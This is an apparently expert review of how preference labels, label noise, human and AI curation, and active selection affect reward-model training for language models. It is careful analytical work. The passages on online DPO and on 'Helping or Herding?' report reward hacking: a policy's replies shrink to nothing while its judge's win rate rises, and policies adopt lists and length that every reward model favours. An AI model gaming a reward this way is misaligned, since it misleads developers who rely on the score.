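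With training sets of equal size, more questions always gave better results than more solutions per question. The difference was larger when the reward model chose from 64 solutions than when it chose from 4. Several solutions to one question probably repeat much of the same information, whereas a new question can add new kinds of mistakes. The same could well be true of human preferences, but this experiment used neither preferences nor human judgments.

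How accuracy grows also depends on how the pairs are built. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied datasets in which each pair consists of the best of N responses and another chosen at random from the same batch. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. A larger N makes the difference in quality clearer, which helps when there are few pairs. But the best responses then appear in most pairs, and middling ones are rarely compared with each other.

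One experiment used a linear head on a frozen Llama network, trained with labels from another reward model. With N = 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The advantage of a large N disappeared when there were plenty of pairs. In a simulation with artificial data, it reversed, and N = 2 was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8 with 131,072 pairs.

A method that needs a quarter as many pairs can still need more human work, because someone first has to find the best of the 16 responses. The paper's figure for this is four comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons. The 2,048 pairs would therefore require 30,720 human judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairs. The method saves labour only if people can pick out the best response at a glance, as they might with images.

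### What gold labels leave out

A gold model gives every response one fixed score, so its labels are consistent unless researchers add noise. People disagree about which response is better, which limits how accurately a reward model can predict their labels. Accuracy measured with human labels therefore has to flatten as it nears that limit, while accuracy measured with noiseless gold labels can keep rising for longer.

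The random noise that Aouad and colleagues added only partly makes up for this. Its rate is realistic, close to the rate at which annotators disagree on HH-RLHF. But each reversal was independent of the others and depended only on the difference in gold reward, so the errors tend to cancel out as the dataset grows. Human disagreement is often systematic instead. If two-thirds of labellers like detailed answers and one-third like short ones, more comparisons will give a more precise estimate of that split, but a single score per response still can't match both groups.

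Gold labels may also be easier to learn than human labels. The gold model is a pretrained language model with a score attached, so it may judge responses by features that the proxies already have. People can respond to things that a pretrained network represents poorly, such as whether a joke is funny or whether advice would work in practice. Human labels could therefore give a lower curve with a different slope. Aouad and colleagues leave the test with human preferences to future work.

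## Label noise, curation and AI-supplied labels

A good reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two annotators agree, though researchers often treat that rate as the limit. Because annotators disagree and make mistakes, a developer may gain more from spending a labelling budget on checking existing labels than on buying new ones. Another model may also be able to supply some of the labels.

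### Why people disagree

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) reviews earlier work and lists ambiguous language and differences in age, gender, race, personal beliefs and expertise as causes of disagreement. Some pairs are also hard to rank because the responses are so similar. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* saw many conversations in which a user had asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words.

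Other disagreements come from mistakes, such as missing a bug in a piece of code, and a more careful annotator would find the right answer. A disagreement over whether a reply should be warm or brief may have no right answer. A developer with only one label per pair can't tell a mistake from a minority preference.

### How agreement bounds accuracy

Suppose a share p of people prefer the first of two responses. Two people picked at random both choose it with probability p², and both choose the other one with probability (1 − p)². They therefore agree with probability

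agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A reward model makes the same prediction no matter who the labeller is. The best it can do is to predict the majority's choice, which matches a random labeller's with probability

best accuracy = max(p, 1 − p)

If 75.5% of people prefer the first response, two people picked at random agree 63% of the time. A model that always predicts the majority's choice matches a random person 75.5% of the time, more often than a second person does, because the second person is sometimes in the minority.

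In a real dataset, p varies from pair to pair. If A is the average agreement, the best possible accuracy lies between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

When people agree 63% of the time, the best predictor's accuracy can be between 63% and 75.5%. It is 75.5% if every pair divides people in the same proportion, and 63% if people are unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. For general instructions, Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73%, which allows a best accuracy of 73% to 83.9%.

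The 63% agreement on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is not a ceiling on reward model accuracy in practice. Yao and colleagues' strongest reward model reached 68.4% on rm-static, which is derived from HH-RLHF. A better model could therefore probably beat the 57% to 62% that the linear probes reached on HH-RLHF. The comparison is approximate because agreement on rm-static may differ from agreement on the whole dataset.

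The same formula also gives the minimum agreement between voters implied by a reward model's accuracy. The largest standard *Skywork-Reward-V2* model scored 77.3% on the Chatbot Arena votes for which Frick and colleagues' best reward model reached 66.6% in 2024. If that result holds up, Arena voters must agree with one another at least 65% of the time. But a reward model that the Skywork researchers trained on 100,000 Arena votes alone scored only 69.4%, so the jump to 77.3% is surprisingly large. They removed training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts and found no remaining contamination in a stricter check. A test on newly collected votes would still be useful.

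The bounds assume that all the labels come from the same population and that each test pair has one person's label. If 75.5% of people prefer the same response in each pair, the best possible accuracy is 75.5% when the test uses one person's label and 85% when it uses the majority vote of three people. Two accuracies measured on human labels may therefore differ only because one test set has more labels per pair.

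Disagreement also makes improvements look smaller. With the same 75.5% split, a reward model that predicts the majority's choice on 90% of pairs would score 70.4% on single labels, and one that predicts it on all pairs would score 75.5%. The ten-point improvement would therefore be measured as about five points.

### Wrong labels in the training set

A wrong training label pushes the scores in the wrong direction, but if wrong labels are random and in the minority, the correct ones outweigh them. Suppose annotators flip each label with probability e, whatever the pair. If the unflipped labels favour a response with probability p, the labels in the dataset favour it with probability

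q = e + (1 − 2e) × p

As long as e is below one half, q is above 50% whenever p is, so a reward model with enough data still learns the correct order, but with a smaller gap in score. With p = 90% and no flips, the Bradley-Terry gap is 2.2. With 30% of labels flipped, q is 66% and the gap falls to 0.66. The weaker signal also takes more data to detect. For pairs on which preferences are close, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels for the same precision, or about six times as many at a 30% flip rate.

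Shen and colleagues tested this by flipping 30% of the training labels in four public datasets. Across datasets and base models, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong, but these percentages overstate how well the models held up, because guessing already scores 50%. The lowest figure, 78.9%, is for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF. At that rate, a model whose best accuracy was 65% would fall to 51%, close to chance. The conclusion is more reasonable for UltraFeedback and the Arena votes, where every model kept at least 92% of its best accuracy.

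The reward models also became less confident, as the formula predicts. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as more labels were flipped, most quickly on HH-RLHF and the Arena votes. As with the compressed scores in Razin and colleagues' experiment, this could slow reinforcement learning while hardly affecting best-of-N sampling.

Systematic labeling errors, such as always preferring the longer of two equally good answers, are more harmful than random flips because they do not cancel out as the dataset grows.

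### Disagreement as a measure of strength

A developer with several verdicts on each pair can use the disagreement instead of averaging it away. A vote of four to none suggests a bigger difference in quality than a vote of three to one, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats the winner the same in both cases. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, add this information by ranking comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response in the stronger comparison a lead of s₁, and the preferred response in the weaker one a lead of s₂. The loss is −log P, where

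P = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

The 1 represents a lead of zero, so the loss also rises if a preferred response scores below its rival. With one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Suppose the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher in one pair and 0.5 points higher in another. The ranking loss is 0.78 if the larger lead belongs to the stronger preference and 1.93 if it belongs to the weaker one. The Bradley-Terry loss totals 0.60 in both cases. The model can therefore learn about distances between scores from the ranking, whereas pairwise labels provide that information only indirectly.

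The researchers tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four human annotations for each pair, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Using agreement among the annotators raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry, and matched the Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time, tested on the theory that people decide faster when they feel strongly, did poorly. MultiPref annotators also had to rate several qualities and write justifications, so the recorded times may be a poor measure of how hard the choice was.

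Part of the benefit comes from the form of the loss. On MultiPref's own test set, the new loss did better than Bradley-Terry even with random rankings and the same number of passes over the data, perhaps because it reduces overfitting. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point gain there seems to depend on real information about strength.

The 30% saving is in the number of pairs, not in human work, because measuring agreement takes several verdicts per pair. A developer could spend the same money on single verdicts for four times as many pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues don't compare these two options, so their result is most useful to developers who already collect several verdicts per pair as a quality check.

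### A loop of human checks and AI labels

The largest test of curation, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from public data that other people had already labelled. Researchers at Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million. Language models had written prompts or responses for more than 99% of the pairs. People checked only a small fraction of the labels, and those checks guided AI models that labelled or filtered the rest.

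In the first stage, language models write notes on each pair, covering the type of task, whether the choice is objective, how controversial it is, and what a good response should contain. Annotators then use these notes and a written protocol to decide which response is better. They must check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They may ask AI assistants for help but are responsible for the verdict. The researchers call these human-checked pairs gold and the AI-labelled pairs silver.

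The loop then runs eight times:

1. The researchers train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, they look for similar pairs in the unchecked pool. They take up to eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, and fewer the more confident it was in the right answer. At 60% confidence, the limit is four pairs, and at 90% it is one.
3. Several language models label the new pairs. Their prompt includes similar gold pairs as examples, and the researchers combine their answers.
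4. The new labels join the silver set, and new human verdicts join the gold set.

Step 2 is a form of active selection, since it collects labels where the reward model is weak. The researchers did not compare it with drawing the same number of pairs at random, so how much it contributes by itself is unknown.

The first stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage used the results to curate tens of millions more without further human work. A pair could keep its original label if the best reward model from the first stage ranked the two responses the same way. Otherwise, language models judged it again with gold examples in their prompt. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it as a second filter.

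Fewer than 20 human annotators together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, less than half a percent of the 26 million. The researchers estimate the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

### Quantity, curation and human verification

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of an early version of the dataset, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. More data did help once it was curated, and the biggest gains came in the second stage, when the researchers added the most data.

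To separate the human contribution from that of the AI filters, the researchers repeated the first stage without human guidance. The table shows the average benchmark score with the starting data and after eight rounds.

| Treatment of the pairs | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| AI filtering | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| AI filtering, with rejected pairs flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |
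| Human-guided filtering | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided filtering, with rejected pairs flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, AI filtering beat no curation by 2 points, and human guidance added almost 5 more. Flipping the labels of rejected pairs and putting them back raised the score by another 4 points with human guidance but by only 0.3 without it. This suggests the human-guided filter mostly rejected pairs with the wrong label, while the AI filter rejected many whose labels were right or debatable. The comparison may understate the human contribution, because the AI-only version worked on pairs that the human-guided loop had collected.

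A second experiment shows which part of the human work mattered. The same annotators curated three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, each time starting from a reward model that scored 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The AI-written notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

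Before curation, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance. Showing someone two responses and asking which is better, which is roughly how most developers collect human labels, added little in this experiment to data that already had labels. The large gain came from careful verification by people who had instructions, time and tools, including AI tools, so an unaided human opinion may help much less.

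The curated data also improved policies. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using either their new 8-billion-parameter reward model or an older one of the same size. The policy averaged 33.2 on four benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 31.6 after training with the old reward model and 40.9 after training with the new one. For a Qwen policy, the corresponding averages were 40.0, 45.9 and 52.3. The benchmarks use AI judges, so these scores don't show how much people would notice the difference.

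Curation on this scale also changes which preferences the dataset contains. Annotators prioritized objective pairs with low controversy and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. About three-quarters of the pairs were objective, and 6% were highly controversial. The researchers acknowledge that fixed guidelines may leave out minority preferences. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing pairs on which people really differ, which makes the data easier to learn but less representative.

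### AI labels in place of human ones

In the Skywork experiments, AI labels without human guidance were hardly better than no curation. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) found no such weakness in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an influential earlier comparison first released in 2023. They trained two reward models on the same pairs, one with the original human labels and one with labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then used each reward model to train a policy and asked people to judge the results.

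| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the policy before reinforcement learning | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the policy before reinforcement learning | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two policies directly, they had no significant preference on summaries or helpful dialogue. On harmlessness, the policy trained on AI labels was clearly better. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

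One strength of these results is that people judged the finished policies. But the reward models and policies were all built on the smallest PaLM 2 model, while the AI labels came from a much larger one. A small reward model may lack the capacity to benefit from any extra information in human labels. The human labels were also ordinary crowd labels for public datasets, so the study doesn't test the careful verification that helped in the Skywork experiments.

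Lee and colleagues also combined human and AI labels and found no improvement over human labels alone. More data should usually help, so the AI labels may have added as much error as information.

### Weighting human and AI labels

A developer could get more from a mixture by weighting each comparison by its usefulness. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tried this on 155,577 human votes from Chatbot Arena. They also had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, label the same pairs, and its labels matched the human votes 68% of the time.

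Arena voters disagree with one another, so even a perfect predictor of the majority would miss many individual votes. The 32% of AI labels that did not match a vote are therefore not necessarily wrong. Gemini's 68% match is close to the 69.4% that the Skywork researchers' reward model reached after training on 100,000 Arena votes, so Gemini predicted individual votes about as well as that model did, although the two were tested on different sets.

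To choose the weights, Driss and colleagues need a small target set of trusted comparisons. They train a reward model to minimise

weighted loss = Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ

where every weight wᵢ starts at 1. After part of the training run, they calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss on the target set. They raise the weights that would have lowered it, reduce the others and continue. Comparisons that make the model worse at predicting the target labels gradually lose influence.

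The test on mixed labels used 45,000 human votes and 110,000 AI labels on other pairs. The target was 3,000 Arena votes on expert questions, and the loss was measured on 547 further votes. Without weights, training on the human votes alone worked best, the AI labels alone did poorly, and the mixture fell in between. With weights, the AI labels came close to the human ones, and the mixture did best. This could explain why Lee and colleagues gained nothing from combining human and AI labels, since the combination is useful only if training can discount the bad labels.

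Weighting the AI labels still relied on 3,000 human target labels. The result shows that a small human-labelled set can make a large AI-labelled one more useful, but it doesn't show that AI labels are enough on their own. The test set is also small, and the researchers measured loss, so the size of the gain in accuracy or policy quality is unknown.

Weighting can also adapt votes on general questions to a specialist subject. One experiment used a target of 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and code, labelled by experts or automatic checks. A reward model trained on all the Arena votes had a test loss of 0.663 without weights and 0.557 with them. Guessing gives 0.693, so the model learned very little about this task from the unweighted votes. A smaller experiment added specialist comparisons to 33,000 Arena votes. The best use of those comparisons was to keep 250 as the target and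 train on the rest, which beat training on all of them however many were available.

Discarding comparisons worked less well than weighting them. The researchers tested three methods that estimate each comparison's value and keep only the best. When the methods kept a tenth of the Arena votes, the test loss rose to between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. Two of the three skewed the data towards pairs in which the shorter response won, and one raised the share of such pairs from 40% to 81%. The reward model may then have learned to favour short responses. Selection can create a pattern that was not in the full data, even if each comparison looks useful on its own.

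The weights can also overfit the target set. In some runs with the expert target, the first few adjustments improved the test loss and later ones made it worse. A developer would therefore need some trusted labels to choose the weights and others to decide when to stop adjusting them.

### Where a human label adds most

*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides the clearest comparison by type of preference. It relabelled its human-checked pairs in four ways and measured how often each new set of labels matched the original verdicts.

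| Source of the new labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

People outscored language models by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 points on subjective ones. Adding AI to human work raised agreement from 81% to 87% on objective pairs, but made almost no difference on subjective pairs until the language models were given similar human verdicts. The test favours methods that resemble the original protocol, in which people used AI tools, so the difference between objective and subjective pairs is better supported than the exact percentages.

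Benchmark results for a panel of the language models used as labellers fit this pattern. The panel scored higher than the best Skywork reward model on two benchmarks of correctness (89.6% to 87.2% and 87.8% to 83.4%), but lower on the human votes from Chatbot Arena (75.7% to 79.8%). The researchers also found language models more reliable than their own annotators on mathematics and code, because few annotators are experts in every kind of problem.

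For a question with a checkable answer, an unaided person's label therefore adds little to one from a strong model with tools, and may be worse. People contribute more there by checking difficult cases and catching errors that the models share. A human label adds more when the right answer depends on what people like, such as a tone of voice or a level of detail. This doesn't apply to every value judgement. For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues got better results from AI labels, perhaps because the norms are widely shared and a model applies them more consistently than a crowd does.

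Human labels should have the greatest advantage for preferences that a model could not guess from its training, like the arbitrary preference for poems mentioning the sun that ICM failed to find. Even then, a developer may not need people to label every pair. In the Skywork loop, around 100,000 human verdicts guided the treatment of 26 million pairs, and Driss and colleagues used 3,000 verdicts to weight 155,000 pairs. But both methods are designed to find one set of correct labels. If users disagree, the developer also needs to know how they divide, which takes verdicts from several of them on the same pair.

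## Choosing comparisons by the model's uncertainty

Gleave and Irving (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work. Developers would therefore like to pay only for comparisons that improve the reward model, for example by skipping pairs it would already get right. The Skywork researchers looked for pairs resembling those their reward model had got wrong, but they didn't check whether random pairs would have worked as well. Two teams have compared selected pairs with random ones on a large set of human-labelled summaries, and neither found that choosing pairs by uncertainty alone worked better on new summaries of the same kind.

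### The selection loop

Active selection starts with a pool of pairs that nobody has labelled and a reward model trained on few labels or none. It then repeats four steps:

1. The reward model makes a prediction for each pair in the pool, or for a random sample of them, and a rule turns the predictions into an estimate of how useful each label would be.
2. The developer sends the highest-rated pairs to the labellers.
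3. The labelled pairs leave the pool and join the training set.
4. The developer trains the reward model on the larger set, which changes its predictions for the next round.

The random baseline uses the same loop but draws the pairs by lot in step 1.

Retraining a large model after every label would be too slow, and labellers work in parallel, so developers usually choose a whole batch of pairs at a time. The model's predictions don't change while they choose the batch, so the rule may select five similar pairs even when a label for one would make the model confident about the other four.

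Researchers can test a selection rule without collecting new labels by using a dataset that people have already labelled. They hide the labels and reveal only those for the pairs the rule selects. The test uses real human judgments, but the rule can select only from pairs already in the dataset.

### Telling ignorance from disagreement

Uncertainty sampling, a simple rule that needs only one reward model, picks the pairs for which the predicted probability is closest to 50%. A prediction of 50% can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, where people are evenly divided over the pair, or epistemic uncertainty, where the model has seen too little data to tell which response people prefer. Collecting more labels reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

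To separate the two, researchers train an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting weights and often in the data they see. The members should agree when the data settle a question, even if the answer is that people are evenly divided, but their predictions may differ when the data leave it open. The table shows invented predictions from four members for two pairs.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
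|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability that people prefer response A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.125 |
| Expected information from a label | 0 bits | 0.40 bits |

Uncertainty sampling treats the pairs alike because both averages are 0.5. The variance rule picks pair 2, where the members disagree. If pₖ is the prediction of member k and p̄ is the average prediction, the variance is

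variance = average of (pₖ − p̄)² over the members

The last row of the table comes from a related rule called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is and runs from 0 bits for a certain one to 1 bit for a probability of 0.5:

information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

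For pair 2, the entropy of the average prediction is 1 bit and the average entropy of the members' own predictions is 0.60 bits, a difference of 0.40 bits. For pair 1, both entropies are 1 bit, so the ensemble should learn nothing from a label.

Thompson sampling picks one ensemble member at random and then chooses the candidate to which that member gives the highest reward. It keeps choosing the same candidate if the members agree on which is best, and varies its choice among their top candidates if they disagree. It therefore collects labels for responses that might be very good and ignores uncertainty about responses to which every member gives a low reward.

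An ensemble can detect epistemic uncertainty only where its members' predictions differ, so here it detects some only for pair 2. There could still be some for pair 1, because four members that all lacked the feature needed to judge a pair might also all predict 0.5.

### The first test on language reward models

Gleave and Irving seem to have been the first to try these rules on reward models built from a pretrained language model. Their main base model had 417 million parameters. Each ensemble member was a copy of it with a new random final layer, and training updated the whole network. They trained each member on its own random half of the comparisons, with double weight, which is a form of bootstrapping.

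The comparisons were human-labelled pairs of Reddit post summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, with 92,858 in the training set. For each label, the researchers drew 16 pairs at random and used the rule to pick one. They repeated this until they had 4,096 labels, and ran uncertainty sampling, the variance rule, Thompson sampling and random choice with five random seeds each. No rule produced significantly more accurate reward models than random choice on unseen Reddit summaries, and none did better on summaries of news articles, which the reward models had not trained on.

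The experiment could have missed a moderate gain. Even with the full training set, this reward model agreed with only 61.8% of the human labels in the test set, so there was little accuracy to gain. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, which suggests that a selection rule that halved the number of labels needed would have had an effect of about that size. The 61.8% figure has a margin of error of 3 points, also from five seeds. If the results with 4,096 labels varied as much, the researchers could have missed a rule that halved the number of labels needed.

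Gleave and Irving attribute the failure of uncertainty sampling to label noise. If every pair were equally noisy, the pairs with the most total uncertainty would also have the most epistemic uncertainty, the part that labels can reduce. But people disagree far more about some summaries than about others, and this variation can outweigh the differences in epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling then tends to select pairs whose labels are close to random. The model's predictions were reasonably well calibrated (when it was 70% sure, it was right about 70% of the time), so poor probabilities don't explain the failure.

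The variance rule and Thompson sampling also failed, which noise doesn't explain, because an ensemble is supposed to separate uncertainty caused by noisy labels from uncertainty caused by too little data. To test whether it did, the researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then drew new labels from these predictions and trained ensembles on them. Because they knew the true probability for every pair in this setup, they could measure each prediction's error and check whether the ensemble's variance was higher where the error was larger.

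Variance across the ensemble was only weakly correlated with error. Their rank correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, so variance accounted for at most 13% of the differences in error. Larger base models raised the correlation modestly, and bootstrapping made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely explain why active selection failed.

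A weak correlation should still help, though. If variance and error both follow a bell curve, the most uncertain of 16 random pairs has a variance about 1.8 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.25 to 0.36, its error would be 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations above average. The variance rule should therefore have found pairs on which the model was clearly more wrong than usual. Perhaps the resulting gain was too small to detect, or the pairs with the largest errors were odd cases and correcting them taught the model little about other pairs.

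### Members that share a base model

Gleave and Irving suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poor because the ensemble members were too similar. All of them started from the same pretrained weights, except in the final layer, so they probably still scored summaries using much the same features. If those features carry little information about whether a summary is faithful to the post, every member will fail to penalize unfaithful summaries, and the estimated uncertainty will be low even though the scores are wrong.

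On this account, pretraining and active selection are hard to combine. A pretrained network needs fewer labels because it already has useful features, and a reward model has to stay close to that network to benefit from them. But staying close removes the disagreement between ensemble members that the selection rule depends on. Most earlier work on ensembles trained each network from scratch, including the experiments in which the variance rule helped with games and simulated robots.

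The members of current ensembles are often even more alike. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, describes an ensemble of small reward networks that all take the activations of one frozen language model as input. The members can weight those activations differently, but none can learn a feature that the frozen model lacks.

In *Helping or Herding?*, a study of reward hacking rather than active selection, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the shared base model matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined each model's starting weights and sample of training text. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times on human comparisons, producing 25 reward models per size. At each size, the 25 were almost equally accurate on unseen comparisons.

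The reward models agreed much less about which of 16 responses was best. The table shows how often two of them picked the same response, first when the two shared a pretrained model and then when they did not. Random picks would agree 6% of the time.

| Parameters | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70%, then 45% | 62%, then 41% |
| 770 million | 65%, then 39% | 58%, then 41% |
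| 3 billion | 57%, then 40% | 55%, then 44% |

Reward models built from the same pretrained model are therefore more alike, as they must be if the conjecture is true. The difference was smaller for the largest models, so the problem may be less severe in the much larger models developers use now.

Reward models pretrained with different seeds can still share errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of five such models, about half of the policy's dialogue responses contained lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long. All five models rewarded these habits, so choosing pairs by the variance of their scores would not have found the comparisons needed to correct them.

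These results confirm the premise of the conjecture but not its conclusion about active selection. To test that conclusion directly, researchers could build one ensemble from five different pretrained models and another from five copies of the same one, then use the variance rule to choose comparisons for each. Each ensemble would need its own random baseline, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with different pretraining seeds pick better responses even without active selection. If Gleave and Irving are right, selection should beat random choice by more in the ensemble with different base models. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained models, which could be used for this test.

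### Several labels for the same post

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) proposes another explanation, that uncertainty rules fill their batches with near-duplicates. The experiments used the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries, with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. Choosing pairs with BALD again did no better than choosing them at random when the model was tested on unseen Reddit summaries.

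The pool contains about 14,000 distinct prompts, each a Reddit post that appears in six or seven pairs on average. If the ensemble is unsure about one of a post's pairs, it will often be unsure about the others. In a typical BALD batch, only about 70% of the prompts were distinct. When the researchers added a term that favours unfamiliar prompts, the reward model needed a third fewer labels than with random choice.

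That improvement makes the null result for BALD more convincing than Gleave and Irving's. Melo and colleagues measured the average log-probability that the reward model gave to the human labels, which is more sensitive to small changes than accuracy is. Their test could detect a saving of a third, and it found no saving for BALD.

It also weakens the claim that similarity between ensemble members is the whole problem. All of these networks read the same frozen activations, yet the researchers report that the uncertainty term and the diversity term both contributed to the improvement. So disagreement between closely related members was still useful once the rule stopped selecting duplicates. Duplicates are less likely to explain Gleave and Irving's own result, because their rule picked each pair from a fresh random sample of 16, so one post could not easily fill a batch.

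BALD did beat random choice on the news summaries. A random sample resembles the pool it comes from, so it should be hardest to beat on test data from the same pool. Uncertain pairs may include more unusual cases, so training on them could better prepare the model for a different kind of text. But Gleave and Irving found no such gain on the same news summaries, so the pattern needs another test.

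### Random choice in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random choice in online DPO, where the policy generates several new responses to each prompt during training, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the policy trains on the labeled pairs. All the judges were AI models. The experiments did not train a reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

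The selection rule first kept the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those for which the policy gave its own responses a low probability on average. From these prompts, it then chose the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which is DPO's score for a response.

This rule differs a lot from the variance rule, although the paper calls it uncertainty-based. High entropy shows that the policy could answer a prompt in many ways, not that it is unsure which answer people would prefer. Choosing the largest reward gap favours pairs on which the policy already has a clear preference. Both pairs in the four-member example have an average prediction of 0.5, which corresponds to a gap of zero, so this part of the rule would rank them last.

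The researchers trained four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They measured each trained policy's win rate, which is how often the judge preferred it to its version before DPO, averaged over three seeds. The table, calculated from the paper's results, counts the task and policy combinations in which each method had the higher win rate.

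| Judge | Random choice ahead | Selection ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 7 | 2 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 0 | 3 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 4 | 5 |
| Three GPT-5 models | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 10 |

Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, but some of those with GPT-5 judges are larger and show clear harm from selection. On general instructions, with GPT-5 as the judge, the largest policy won 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on selected ones. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the smallest policy won 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with selected ones.

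Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice. This matters when an AI judge supplies labels almost instantly. It would matter less with human labels. Gleave and Irving allow five minutes for a person to judge one comparison, which is longer than the extra 172 seconds, even if that extra time produced only one better-chosen comparison.

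### Collapsing policies

The one apparent benefit of selection was that it prevented some policies from collapsing. The researchers also tested each policy on seven standard benchmarks. After harmlessness training with the Beaver judge, the average accuracy of Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter policy, fell by 9.6 points with random choice and did not change with selection. With DeBERTa, it fell by 12.4 points with random choice and 0.4 points with selection.

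The results behind these averages varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation for random choice with Beaver was 15.9 points, which is consistent with one run in three losing about 30 points and the others almost nothing. In the paper's example of such a collapse, Gemma-2B's responses to 16 test prompts shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing over 500 training steps, while the judge's win rate rose above 70%. This is reward hacking, and a developer who looked only at the win rate would have mistaken it for progress.

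Across all 27 combinations in the table, average benchmark accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six cases with random choice and three with selection. Selection did not always help. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with either method. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selection and gained 1.1 with random choice. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may stabilise fragile training. But each combination had three seeds, and a large drop may reflect the collapse of just one, so the difference between six cases and three could easily be chance.

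### Does a rich pool leave nothing to select?

Oh and colleagues think random choice did well because the pool was already full of useful pairs. In online DPO, every candidate is a recent response from the policy itself, so almost any pair is relevant to training it. If most pairs are about equally useful, selecting the best ones adds little. They also argue that modern base models need only light steering, which a broad random sample provides.

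This could explain why selection didn't help, but not why it did worse with every GPT-5 judge. The preference for large reward gaps may be part of the reason. A label that confirms a confident prediction changes the policy very little, and the rule may have selected many pairs that received such labels. The paper doesn't test either explanation. Testing the paper's own explanation would require applying one rule to pools of different quality, such as fresh responses from the policy and old responses from another model.

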